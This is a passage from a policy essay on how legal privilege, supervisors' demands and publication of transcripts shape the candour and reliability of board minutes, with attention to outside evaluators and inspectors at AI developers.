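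Several lawyers were more willing to request a report when the company's security had been good, and less willing when it had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. This may be the most troubling finding for anyone who relies on company records, because a collection of such reports would make companies look more careful than they were.

The lawyers reasonably argued that early theories about an attack are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive immediately decided that the hackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later disproved this. Many lawyers also thought that oral recommendations were good enough. Most of the investigators disagreed, because staff leave and a security team has trouble getting money for a fix without written evidence that outside experts recommended it. One investigator noted that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses over the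 phone for a client to block.

The researchers acknowledge that interviews cannot prove how common a practice is or what causes it. They took notes instead of recording, because recording made people uncomfortable, though they later sent participants a summary to check. They did not interview companies' own general counsel, who would be most likely to handle a board's minutes. Some of the harshest descriptions came from lawyers at large firms talking about cheaper competitors. Woods told The Stack, a technology news site, that the extreme approach is much less common in the UK, where lawsuits over breaches matter less. A companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), also reports 69 expert interviews and adds an online workshop to validate the results, but its interviewees were probably the same people.

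A launch decision is closer to the security assessments that companies commission before an attack, and the interviews about those were less alarming. Most participants thought that companies would keep commissioning them even without privilege because the benefits were so large. But some lawyers toned assessments down, and one responded to a "terrible" assessment by asking the forensic team to leave it permanently in draft. If AI developers' lawyers behave similarly, the safety tests will still take place, but the paper that reaches the board may be milder than the testers' view.

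The lawyers' reaction to the 2020 rulings also suggests that weakening privilege may not lead to better records. The courts made it easier for opponents to obtain written reports, and the lawyers said they responded by having fewer written.

### The Post Office calls

A British case from 2013 involves the cruder idea that an organisation need not disclose what it has not written down. The Post Office had for years prosecuted people who ran its branches, using figures from its accounting software, Horizon. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in appeals that centred on Horizon's reliability, according to *Hamilton & Ors v Post Office Ltd* (2021), a summary by the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court.

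In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at the law firm Cartwright King, advised the Post Office to collect everything it knew about Horizon's faults in one place, so that it could disclose what defendants were entitled to see. The Post Office set up a weekly conference call, and someone was to take minutes. After the third call Clarke wrote a further advice, *Disclosure The Duty to Record and Retain Material* (2013), dated 2 August and now in evidence at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. In it he listed what others had told him. Someone had typed and emailed the minutes of an earlier call, and an instruction had followed to destroy them, reported to Clarke with the word "shredded". Handwritten minutes were to go to the head of security untyped. Someone had also advised the Post Office, "If it's not minuted it's not in the public domain and therefore not disclosable."

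Clarke replied that this was wrong in criminal law. A prosecutor has a duty to record and keep relevant material, and an investigator who knows of a fault in Horizon still knows of it if nobody writes it down. If people decided not to keep records partly to avoid later disclosure, that might amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice.

Susan Crichton, the Post Office's general counsel, answered two weeks later in *Letter to Andy Cash from Susan Crichton re Horizon Calls* (2013). She referred to statements "purportedly made", said they did not represent the Post Office's position, and promised that minute-taking would continue. It did continue, since the Post Office's *Regular Call re Horizon Issues* (2013) covers the call on 7 August, and the Post Office's minutes of 28 August mention that a participant had circulated the previous set.

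These documents show that Clarke received a report of shredding and took it seriously enough to give formal written advice, and that the Post Office disowned the alleged statements. They do not show whether anyone destroyed minutes or who gave the instruction. Clarke was repeating what others had told him. In his 2024 evidence to the inquiry, he called the instruction a "deliberate back-covering exercise", but The Independent's *Post Office staff defended Horizon in 'an almost religious panic', inquiry told* (2024) still said the head of security had "allegedly" given it.

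The calls were working meetings, not board meetings, and the reported worry was about disclosure to defendants, not the loss of privilege. Clarke's remedy is also hard to apply to boards because it depended on the special duties of a prosecutor, and he expressly left civil law aside. Ordinary company law has no comparable rule requiring directors to record what they know about a dangerous product.

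### Selective waiver

A company normally loses privilege over a document when it shows it to an outsider. Selective waiver would be an exception that let the company show a privileged document to one outsider, such as a regulator, and still withhold it from everyone else. Most federal appeals courts have refused to allow this. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), holding that disclosure to the government waives privilege "as to the world at large", according to a summary by the law firm K&L Gates. The Eighth Circuit accepted selective waiver in 1978, but few courts have followed it. The Second Circuit in 1993 left open the possibility of selective waiver for companies that first sign a confidentiality agreement with the agency, while the Sixth Circuit in 2002 rejected it even for companies with such an agreement.

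Supporters of selective waiver argue that it would let regulators see more. Courts answer that privilege exists to help people talk to their lawyers, not to the government, and that a company should not be able to use a document with one audience and hide it from another. Both sides seem partly right, and the choice between them is probably better left to legislators.

Congress made that choice for banks in 2006. Under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the US Code (OpenJurist, *12 USC 1828*), a person who submits information to a federal banking agency, state bank supervisor or foreign banking authority "for any purpose" in a supervisory or regulatory process does not waive privilege as to anyone else. Congress later added the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to the list. Without this protection, banks would have to choose between their disclosure obligations and their privilege, as the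 law firm Lathrop GPM explains in *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified*.

The statute does not expressly require banks to hand over privileged papers. Bank regulators claim the power to demand them under their general authority to examine banks. Cleary Gottlieb and six other law firms reply that Congress can override privilege only in explicit words, and they quote a 1997 Federal Reserve document that left the question to the courts. In practice, banks are under considerable pressure to cooperate with agencies that examine them continually.

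### Showing the minutes to an evaluator or an inspector

An AI developer that gives its minutes to an outsider risks losing privilege only over the privileged passages. The unfinished tests, the rival's launch and the director's request for a delay are facts or business discussion, so privilege is no reason to withhold them. The hard cases are legal advice and any discussion the directors mixed with it.

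Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI developer under an agreement with it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting them. If a developer shows an evaluator a privileged passage, a court would probably find that it had waived privilege. A confidentiality clause would bind the evaluator, but it would not stop a shareholder from demanding the passage in a lawsuit. The developer could not easily argue that the agreement forced it to disclose the passage. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology claimed that its disclosure was involuntary after it gave privileged papers to a Defense Department audit agency, but the First Circuit held that the disclosure was voluntary, even if MIT made the choice when it became a defence contractor (Mondaq,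 *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*).

A developer has two partial ways around this. Work-product protection generally survives disclosure to someone who is not an adversary, so the developer might safely show an evaluator a memo that counsel wrote for an expected lawsuit, though probably not if the evaluator could publish it. Counsel could also hire the evaluator to help give legal advice, which may bring their communications within privilege, but the evaluator would then work for the company's lawyer, as forensic firms do in breach cases. A lawyer at one breach-response practice told Schwarcz and colleagues that "when we say jump", the cybersecurity firms ask how high. An evaluator in that position could hardly publish independent findings.

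An embedded inspector, a government official stationed inside a company and legally empowered to see records and question staff, would have more authority but might face the same redactions. If Congress gave inspectors access to "all records" without mentioning privilege, developers could make the argument that the seven law firms make for banks. A developer that chose to hand over privileged passages would risk losing privilege against private plaintiffs in most of the country, so its lawyers would have good reason to refuse even if the directors had nothing to hide from the inspector.

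A statute like the one for banks would largely remove that reason. Section 1828(x) itself would not help, because it protects submissions to banking authorities, not to an agency that inspects AI developers. Congress would have to name the new agency and say whether the protection extends to private evaluators working on its behalf. If Congress wanted inspectors to have a right to the passages, it would also have to say so explicitly.

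Even then a developer might hesitate. The bank statute preserves privilege against everyone "other than such agency", so it does not stop the agency from using the papers against the bank. A developer that fears a fine from its inspector would still prefer counsel to give difficult advice orally. The inspector could then question counsel directly. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* reports that bank regulators can interview in-house lawyers in full, and recommends putting on record that the interview does not waive privilege for other purposes. But if the launch was two years earlier, the answers would depend on how well counsel remembered the meeting.

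## How demands for evidence of challenge are met on paper

Lawsuits and legal privilege tend to keep disagreement out of the minutes that outsiders read, but since the 2008 financial crisis bank supervisors have wanted evidence that directors challenge management. This gives banks a reason to mention challenge in their minutes even when there was little of it. An inspector at an AI developer would want the same evidence about a launch decision, but asking for it could make it less reliable.

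### How a criticism becomes a sentence

Some supervisors sit in on board meetings, but many judge a board afterwards, partly from documents. Suppose a bank examiner reads a year of minutes that, for every risky proposal, record only that "the Board noted the report" and resolved to approve. She can't tell whether the directors said nothing or the secretary left out their questions. Either would worry her, so she tells the bank that its minutes contain little evidence of challenge and sets a date for its response.

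To answer an examiner's criticism, the bank can try to get its directors to ask harder questions, which may mean rewriting the board packs, lengthening the meetings or finding new directors. The secretary can also start writing "directors challenged management's assumptions", which takes almost no effort and can start at the next meeting. A busy bank will probably change the wording first. When the examiner returns, she finds the expected sentence and closes the criticism.

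Minutes can meet a demand for evidence of challenge without anyone lying, because "challenge" is a loose word. If a director asks when the last two tests will finish, "a director asked about testing" and "directors challenged management on testing" are both defensible descriptions. The usual rule against inserting points into minutes does not exclude the stronger wording, because the director did make a point. Directors can also ask a prepared question that management has already seen. The minute of that exchange would be accurate, and the secretary's notes would support it.

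Demands for evidence of challenge probably change the minutes of uneventful meetings most. Secretaries already had some reason to mention a serious argument, but they had no reason to call a routine question a "challenge" until examiners began looking for the word.

### What the OCC asked for

The best-known American version of the demand comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. After the financial crisis, it developed "heightened expectations" for large banks, which it began communicating informally in 2010. Banking Exchange's *OCC to raise large bank bar* lists five of them, including "credible challenge". In 2014 the OCC turned the expectations into written guidelines for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Under the guidelines, directors should "question, challenge, and when necessary, oppose" management's recommendations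 and decisions if they could endanger the bank or expose it to more risk than the board has agreed to accept.

The OCC (2014) said that during the crisis some directors at certain banks did not fully understand the risks their banks were running. It concluded that those directors had failed to evaluate management's proposals critically in the years before the crisis. As part of its remedy, it said that directors should have time to read and understand what they receive, and that they may rely on reports from the bank's risk managers and internal auditors when they question management.

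Some commenters on the draft warned that the standard would promote confrontation at board meetings and make directors and managers less candid with each other. They also argued that an emphasis on opposition would distract from assessing how active a board really was. The OCC kept the standard but said it did not want a "compliance exercise" or "scripted meetings" and did not expect directors to oppose management at every meeting. It planned to check compliance mainly through frequent conversations between examiners and directors. Its explanation of the standard does not mention minutes.

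The OCC saw the danger of box-ticking from the start and chose to have examiners talk to directors, which partly avoids it. An examiner can't question the minutes, but can ask a director what he wanted to know, what management answered and whether he was satisfied. A director who only sat through the meeting will struggle with the second or third question.

Banks still had good reason to want something on paper. If a bank falls short of the guidelines, the OCC can ask for a corrective plan, due within 30 days. If the plan is inadequate or the bank doesn't follow it, the OCC can issue a public order and enforce it in court or through fines. A bank that might have to prove its directors challenged management would be unwise to rely on an examiner's memory of a conversation. Minutes are the obvious place to record the challenge, even though the OCC did not ask for it there.

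Under another part of the guidelines, risk managers should tell the board, or its risk committee, about significant cases in which they assess a risk differently from the chief executive. This part may be more useful to someone trying to learn how a bank weighed a risk. At an AI developer, the safety lead would tell directors if she rated the danger of a release higher than the chief executive did. If she did so in writing before the meeting, there would be a record of her objection in her own words, however the secretary later summarized the discussion.

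### The Federal Reserve and the FDIC

The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own most large American banks. Its *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021), usually called SR 21-3, describes five attributes of an effective board and applies to domestic holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. Examiners use these attributes when rating a company's governance and controls, according to Debevoise's *Federal Reserve Board Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021), which also describes an effort to separate directors' responsibilities more clearly from management's.

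A company can comply with a rule, but when an examiner rates its board against a description of an effective one, the company has to persuade the examiner that the board fits. Minutes, which the company writes itself, are an easy way to do this if they show directors repeatedly questioning management.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, proposed its own governance guidelines in October 2023. They would have applied to banks with at least $10 billion in assets, much lower than the OCC's threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025) describes the proposed expectations for boards and risk management as prescriptive and "process-oriented". The FDIC (2025) announced on 3 March that its board had approved withdrawing the guidelines, which never took effect. The agency would have to publish a new proposal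 to revive them.

### The American retreat

American regulators have since begun to withdraw from this kind of supervision. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for its guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of banks they cover from 38 to eight. It cited the credible challenge standard as an example of how prescriptive the guidelines are, and asked whether to remove or refine the standard, or rescind the guidelines altogether. It estimated that the guidelines' paperwork takes 3,776 hours per bank, but did not separate out the hours spent showing challenge.

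On 24 August 2026 the OCC's guidelines still had the $50 billion threshold, so the standard applied to the same group of banks as before. The Federal Reserve's guidance was also still in place in 2026. But on 27 August the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule that may matter more in practice, because it limits what their examiners can do about a weak record.

The rule, which takes effect on 2 November 2026, limits the use of the "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that a bank has to correct. Examiners can issue one only for a violation of banking law or for an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm to the bank or a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. According to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026), the aim is to move supervision away from less consequential concerns about policies,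 procedures and documentation. Examiners can still mention a smaller weakness as a "supervisory observation", but the bank does not have to correct it or show it to the board. The definition of financial harm covers every component of the standard bank rating except management, according to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026).

An examiner who finds no challenge in a bank's minutes will usually need to link its absence to a likely financial loss before she can require the bank to do anything. That should reduce the pressure on banks supervised by the OCC and the FDIC to show challenge in their minutes, since a bank can ignore an observation about them. Some banks may stop padding their minutes as a result, and some may stop recording real challenges.

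The rule could also unintentionally lead examiners to talk to directors less and read documents more. They will have to support their findings with "objective facts and sound reasoning", and a document is easier to defend as an objective fact than an impression from a conversation. If so, they will give up the method that the OCC originally chose to avoid scripted meetings.

### Australia and the UK

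In Australia, much of the pressure for evidence of challenge came from two reports on particular companies. In 2018 a panel appointed by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the banking supervisor, criticized the board of Commonwealth Bank for inadequate oversight and challenge on non-financial risks, such as the risk of breaking money-laundering law. In 2019 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and markets, reported on how the boards of seven large financial companies oversaw the same kind of risk. Both inquiries took place after the meetings and relied heavily on documents and interviews.

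Neither report is a rule, so a later government has nothing to repeal. Their influence in 2026 depends on whether boards expect the next inquiry to look for the same things. Directors gained another reason to want their questions on record after a public dispute over whether one director had challenged management at a 2016 Commonwealth Bank meeting.

Standard wording can also spread without any supervisor. Section 172 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to promote the company's success. They must also "have regard" to a list of matters that includes the long-term consequences of a decision, the interests of employees and the effect on the community and the environment. The section does not require the minutes to mention any of these, but a cautious secretary can protect the directors by adding a sentence saying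 the board had regard to all of them, and can reuse that sentence for decisions as different as a factory closure and a change of auditor.

GC100, an association of senior lawyers and company secretaries at the UK's largest listed companies, has advised against routinely reciting the section 172 matters. A later reader cannot tell from a recital of the whole list which matters were important to the decision. The Australian professional bodies also warn against defensive drafting, though their own suggested wording, "the board enquired", could easily become a stock phrase. Boilerplate may also give directors little protection, since UK courts tend to discount it.

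### How much evidence there is of box-ticking

Most of the evidence that boards meet these demands on paper is testimony from people in the business. The respondent who complained to ICSA about directors' flattering edits spoke from experience but could not say how common such edits are. The commenters who objected to credible challenge in 2014 predicted confrontation and lost candour, which is nearly the opposite of challenge that appears only in the minutes. The OCC describes those who wrote about the guidelines as financial institutions and trade associations, among others, and many of them would have preferred lighter rules anyway.

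The OCC's 2025 proposal is weak evidence too. It argues that the guidelines are burdensome and distract boards from their main work, but it doesn't report that banks padded their minutes, even though the agency had 11 years of experience with the standard and such a finding would have helped its case. To support its criticism of supervision in general, it quotes testimony from a 2023 congressional hearing that examiners focus "overwhelmingly" on processes. That may be right, but it doesn't show what banks wrote in response.

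If the word "challenge" appears twice as often in a bank's minutes after an examiner's criticism, the directors may be challenging management twice as often, or the secretary may be using the word more freely. A researcher could not tell which from word counts alone, and would need an independent account of meetings held before and after the criticism, such as recordings or the secretary's notes.

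If the OCC raises its threshold, it could partly test whether demanding evidence of challenge produces real challenge or only mentions of it in the minutes. About 30 banks would no longer be covered by the guidelines and eight still would, but OCC examiners could read the minutes of both groups. If mentions of challenge fell sharply at the 30 banks while their boards delayed, amended and rejected proposals as often as before, many of the earlier mentions were probably written for examiners. If the boards also delayed, amended and rejected proposals less often, that would suggest the demand had been producing some real challenge.

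### The supervisors' reply

Supervisors can fairly answer that a demand for evidence may change how directors behave as well as what the secretary writes. A director who knows that an examiner will look for her questions has a reason to read the board pack properly. She also has an excuse to ask hard questions, which matters on a board where everyone likes the chief executive. The chair may leave more time for discussion, and managers who expect a hard question may fix the problem before the meeting.

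This reply is plausible, but supporters of the demand have no better measurements than its critics. The reply is also more convincing for some demands than others. If the examiner wants to know what the directors asked and what happened as a result, somebody has to have asked something, but if a sentence containing the word "challenge" is enough, the board need only change its minutes. Even a real question may be a poor one if a director asks it mainly to have it recorded.

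Supervisors and inspectors also want different things from the minutes. A supervisor who mainly wants boards to challenge management more often can consider a demand for evidence of challenge successful if they do, even if the minutes become unreliable. But an inspector who later wants to find out what happened at one meeting needs to be able to tell from the minutes whether anyone challenged management.

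### What a mention of challenge is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much information an inspector could lose. Of 200 board meetings, 100 included a real challenge. Before any supervisor asks for evidence, the minutes mention challenge in 60 per cent of the meetings that had it and 10 per cent of those that did not. The supervisor's demand then raises these rates to 95 per cent and 80 per cent.

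| | Before the demand | After the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes mention a challenge that happened | 60 | 95 |
| Minutes mention a challenge that did not happen | 10 | 80 |
| Minutes omit a challenge that happened | 40 | 5 |
| No challenge, and none in the minutes | 90 | 20 |
| Chance of a real challenge if the minutes mention one | 86% | 54% |
| Chance of a real challenge if the minutes are silent | 31% | 20% |

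An inspector who knows nothing else about a meeting would put the chance that a challenge took place at 50 per cent. Before the demand for evidence of challenge, 70 sets of minutes mention a challenge and 60 of them are correct, so a mention raises the chance to 86 per cent. After the demand, 175 sets mention one but only 95 are correct, so a mention raises the chance to just 54 per cent and is almost useless as evidence.

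Silence becomes more informative after the demand, because it now lowers the chance that a challenge took place to 20 per cent instead of 31. A secretary who knows that an examiner is looking for challenge and still leaves it out probably had nothing to record as challenge. But only 25 sets of minutes are now silent, down from 130. If the inspector assumes that a challenge took place when the minutes mention one, and only then, she is right about 150 of the 200 meetings before the demand and 115 after it. She would be right about roughly 100 if she tossed a coin.

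The same calculation works for other starting points if the inspector uses odds:

> odds after reading a mention = odds before × (rate of mentions when there was a challenge ÷ rate of mentions when there was none)

The ratio in brackets is 60 ÷ 10, or 6, before the demand, and 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, after it. Suppose the inspector has heard from former staff that a board is passive, and thinks there was a challenge at only one meeting in five, which is odds of 1 to 4. A mention in the minutes would have raised her estimate from 20 per cent to 60 before the demand, but raises it only to 23 after.

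Nearly all the damage comes from minutes that record a challenge when there was none. Suppose the demand had raised the share of real challenges that were recorded from 60 to 95 per cent, while the share of meetings without a challenge whose minutes mentioned one stayed at 10 per cent. The minutes would then have become better evidence, with a 90 per cent chance of a real challenge where one was mentioned and only a 5 per cent chance where none was. So it can make sense for a supervisor to ask for challenge to appear in the minutes, provided that secretaries can't easily add it when it didn't happen. A particular question and its answer are harder to add than a general phrase, because the director and the manager would both have to accept an account of an exchange they don't remember.

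Suppose the supervisors are right that the demand also works as intended, and the number of meetings with a real challenge rises from 100 to 150. With the new rates of 95 and 80 per cent, a mention in the minutes now means a 78 per cent chance of a real challenge, up from 54. The increase comes from the boards' improvement. An inspector who had not opened the minutes would already put the chance at 75 per cent, so the mention adds only three points.

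Reading more minutes adds little evidence of challenge if the secretary copies the sentence recording it from one month to the next. If an inspector initially thought a board was equally likely to challenge management always or never, 12 independent mentions in 12 monthly minutes would raise the probability that it always does to about 89 per cent. Copied mentions are together worth little more than one.

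### The launch minute, written for a supervisor

Suppose the board of the invented AI developer expects an inspector to look for challenge in its minute on Model M. One director asked for a two-week delay, so the secretary can truthfully record a challenge. The padded version below would do more to satisfy an inspector with a checklist than the version counsel edited, but it still omits the two unfinished tests, the length of the proposed delay and why the request failed. Most of its wording would also fit a meeting where the only question was about the date of the press release.

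> *Release of Model M.* The Board received management's paper and the safety lead's report. Directors constructively challenged management on the status of testing, the timing of release and competitive conditions, and management responded to the Board's satisfaction. Having had regard to the long-term consequences of the decision and the interests of users, employees and the wider community, and following robust discussion, the Board resolved to approve the release.

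## What research shows about minutes, recording and candour

Few boards keep recordings of their meetings, so an inspector who suspects that the Model M minute is padded usually can't check it against one. Researchers have come close to this comparison for two unusual kinds of group: central bank committees, one of which publishes full transcripts, and Israeli state-held companies whose secretaries wrote down what each person said.

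Minutes may show no objection because the secretary left it out, because a director kept quiet knowing that others would read the minutes, or because nobody objected. Recording the meeting would recover an objection that the secretary omitted, but it might lead directors to keep more objections to themselves. How much a summary leaves out is therefore a separate question from how people behave when they expect it to be read.

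### A committee with both minutes and transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates in the United States, usually at eight meetings a year. When every seat is filled, seven governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the 12 presidents of its regional banks take part in the discussion, but only 12 of the 19 vote. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes of each meeting and, five years later, a nearly complete transcript.

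FOMC minutes use words such as "several" or "most" to show how many members held a view. *The FOMC Meeting Minutes* (2017), a Federal Reserve staff note, calls these "counting words". A reader can at least tell a lone objector from a large minority, which many company minutes don't allow.

Apel, Blix Grimaldi and Hull (2019), in *How Much Information Do Monetary Policy Committees Disclose?*, used a computer to compare the minutes with the transcripts. They counted phrases that pointed towards higher interest rates, such as "inflation" within seven words of "rising", and phrases that pointed towards lower ones. They then gave each document a score:

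> score = 1 + (phrases for higher rates − phrases for lower rates) ÷ (all such phrases)

A document with 30 phrases for higher rates and 10 for lower ones scores 1.5, and an evenly balanced document scores 1.

In most periods the minutes and the transcripts had similar scores. The gaps were largest before the 2001 recession, when the transcripts scored further towards lower rates than the minutes, and in the recovery that followed, when the transcripts scored further towards higher rates. Someone who read only the minutes would usually have known which way the committee was leaning, but could have underestimated how far.

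Apel and colleagues also tested how well each record predicted the committee's later decisions. The minutes had some predictive value on their own, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added the transcripts. The minutes can still contain useful information, because when two measures move closely together, nearly all the predictive value in a statistical model may be attributed to the slightly better one.

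Agreement among members was also informative, and the researchers could measure it only from the transcripts. They trained a model on speeches from the US Congress, where a speaker's vote shows whether he supported the bill, and then applied it to the FOMC. Agreement tended to increase before the committee raised interest rates. This measure is rougher than the word counts because a model trained on politicians' speeches may misclassify those of central bankers, who disagree more politely.

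These methods give little information about whether the minutes kept a particular objection. If a secretary deletes the one argument that nearly changed the decision, the score for the whole document may barely change, even though an inspector would need that argument to understand why the board rejected a two-week delay.

The FOMC's minutes are also written in nearly ideal conditions. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes how staff recorded the meetings and transcribed the tapes to help the people writing the minutes. A company secretary usually has only her own notes. The minute-writers have also known since 1993 that anyone will eventually be able to check their work against published transcripts. According to Apel and colleagues, Acosta compared the minutes with the transcripts and found that the committee became significantly more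 transparent after the 1993 decision to publish them. The prospect of a fuller record may therefore improve the summary, though the change may have had other causes.

### What members did once they expected readers

Before October 1993, most FOMC members believed that staff erased the meeting tapes after using them to prepare the minutes. Then, under pressure from Congress, they learned that typed transcripts going back to the 1970s were still in the archives. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. Members assumed it would do the same with future transcripts, although this became formal policy only in February 1995.

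This gave researchers a natural experiment, a real-world change that they can analyse somewhat as if they had arranged it. The same people had spoken for years believing their discussions were private, and then kept speaking while expecting others to read what they said. They had not asked for the change, and it was not a response to any problem with their debates.

Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, had told Congress that publication would discourage members from trying out half-formed ideas, and that the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested part of this prediction. They modelled how members who care about their careers would behave in public and in private, then compared disagreement in the FOMC's discussions before and after 1993, when members learned that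 transcripts would be published. They found that members became more reluctant to voice dissent after that.

Researchers have to look for this dissent in what members said, because members almost always voted with Greenspan. Meade read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and classified 1,205 statements of preference by whether the member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. Hansen and colleagues, who used her data, report that she found substantially more dissent in the discussion than in the votes. A unanimous vote to release an AI model could also follow real disagreement.

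Comparing the years before and after 1993 could mislead because the economy changed too. Members may have disagreed less because the right interest rate was clearer. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones in the same meetings. A newcomer whose reputation is still uncertain has more to gain or lose from a published transcript than someone who has spent decades at the Federal Reserve. If the transcripts changed behaviour because members worried about their careers, newcomers should have changed most.

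The study covers the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after. It treats two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members present prepared views. In the policy discussion, Greenspan usually spoke first and the others responded to his proposal, which left more room for spontaneous argument but also created more pressure to agree.

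The table gives their main results. The first two columns of figures compare the average member before and after November 1993. The last two show how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years of experience at the Federal Reserve.

| | All members, economic discussion | All members, policy discussion | Newcomers against veterans, economic discussion | Newcomers against veterans, policy discussion |
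|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% (weak evidence) | +29.9% | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Separate statements | no clear change | −15.7% | no clear difference | −33.7% |
| Questions | no clear change | −29.4% | no clear difference | −52.1% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53.2% | +44.6% | +48.1% | +77.8% |

In the policy discussion, members spoke for longer but less often, and asked far fewer questions. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a move from conversation towards prepared speeches. Newcomers cut back most on questions.

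Some of the average fall in short remarks may be due to editing. After 1993 the Federal Reserve began to "lightly edit" the transcripts for readability, which could have removed small interruptions. Editing would distort the comparison between newcomers and veterans much less, since the editors presumably treated everyone in a meeting alike.

Hansen and colleagues found evidence of two effects that economists had predicted. The first, *discipline*, is that people prepare better because outsiders will judge their work. Newcomers cited more data throughout the meeting and raised a wider range of subjects in the economic discussion, as one would expect if they had prepared more. The second, *conformity*, is that people avoid standing out. In the policy discussion, newcomers kept to fewer subjects, and their estimated probability of not dissenting from Greenspan rose by 3.5 per cent relative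 to veterans.

That last figure is small, and it was estimated from the subjects members discussed, using Meade's classifications, rather than by counting objections. The same measure showed no significant change across all members. The evidence that publication reduced open disagreement is therefore weaker than the evidence that it reduced questions and back-and-forth. But the lost questions also matter to an inspector looking for challenge, because a director often discovers that she disagrees with a proposal only after asking about it and getting a poor answer.

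The increase in data could also have been partly for show. *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* (2015), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post about another text study of the 1993 change, suggests that members began to discuss subjects the public cares about even when they would have raised something else in private, perhaps in the hope of promotion, books or speaking fees.

To check whether newcomers were contributing anything useful, Hansen and colleagues measured how much other members went on to discuss the subjects newcomers raised. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan. The researchers conclude that discipline was at least as important as conformity. This is reasonable evidence that newcomers were not just showing off, but it doesn't show whether the committee's decisions improved.

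Members could also have moved their frank conversations outside the meetings. Greenspan used to visit the other governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The regional presidents worked in other cities and had fewer chances for such talks, yet the results were stronger for the presidents alone. Private conversations are therefore unlikely to explain the findings. The governors may still have moved some of their questions to these conversations, which neither the minutes nor the transcripts would include.

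### When Sweden put names in the minutes

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, made a smaller change that is closer to the choices a company secretary faces. Until May 2007 its minutes used phrases such as "one member considered". From the next meeting, the bank named the speakers and published the minutes about ten days later, so members could be held to their words without a five-year delay.

Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee*, compared 59 meetings with anonymous minutes and 66 with minutes that named the speakers. They found that when speakers were named, members put more effort into explaining their views, interacted less with each other, and referred more often to their own earlier positions. The average number of separate contributions in the minutes fell from about 18 per meeting to 14.

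This study has no transcripts, so it cannot fully separate a change in the discussion from a change in how the minutes were written. Apel and colleagues note that the older minutes read more like an account of the discussion, while the later ones more often quoted questions directly. If a secretary starts presenting each member's position in turn instead of summarizing the exchange, the minutes will contain less interaction even if members talk to each other as much as before. The Riksbank had also begun publishing a forecast of its own interest rate a few months earlier, which gave members something new to discuss, though the researchers tried to separate the two effects.

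The Riksbank's board also had little left to decide by the time of the minuted meeting. Members had worked with staff on forecasts and options for weeks, and in a confidential survey they reported that they very rarely went into the meeting unsure how they would vote. Lars Svensson, a former member, described the final meeting as a summary of the earlier ones. Good minutes of that meeting could explain each member's final position and still omit the argument that changed someone's mind two weeks earlier.

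Opinions differ on whether naming members in the minutes improved decisions. Two outside reviewers of Swedish monetary policy thought the meetings had become "something of a spectator sport" that could exaggerate divisions, though they did not blame the named minutes for this. Martin Flodén, who served on the board for 11 years, thought named minutes made members take responsibility for their positions and stopped them changing their minds without a good reason. He suspected the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

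The Riksbank's board members are expected to hold and defend individual views and decide by majority vote, whereas the FOMC under Greenspan had a strong norm of consensus. Naming dissenters therefore probably discourages candour more in a group that values unanimity, as many company boards do.

### Near-verbatim minutes from eleven boards

The best evidence from company boards comes from an Israeli study, *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), which used a year of unusually detailed minutes from each of 11 companies. The state owned nine of the companies outright and about half of each of the other two. The minutes ran to 4,758 pages, an average of 14 per board meeting, and included every participant's statements. The researchers received them with no sensitive passages removed.

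Schwartz-Ziv classified 2,459 items from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. For each item she noted whether the board made a decision or only received an update, whether it saw more than one option, whether it followed the chief executive's proposal and whether the directors voted together. She did all the coding herself and reviewed it at least twice, but no one independently checked her judgment.

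About 67 per cent of the items concerned supervision, such as audits, financial reports and staff benefits, and only about 1 per cent concerned strategy. Management gave boards a single option for 99 per cent of the decisions they made. Directors still asked for more information on 8 per cent of the items and took some initiative on 8.1 per cent. In 63 per cent of meetings, they did at least one of these things or declined to follow the chief executive in a vote.

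Boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5 per cent of decisions, or one in 40, according to the abstract of the journal version, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013). This matches the detailed results and is the figure to use. It includes outright rejections (0.9 per cent) and decisions that followed the proposal only in part. The abstract of the 2011 working paper gives 3.3 per cent, but the body of that paper gives 2.5 per cent and uses 3.3 per cent for decisions on which the directors did not vote unanimously. A post by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach on the Harvard Law School Forum gives 3.3 per cent for both disagreement with the chief executive and non-unanimous votes.

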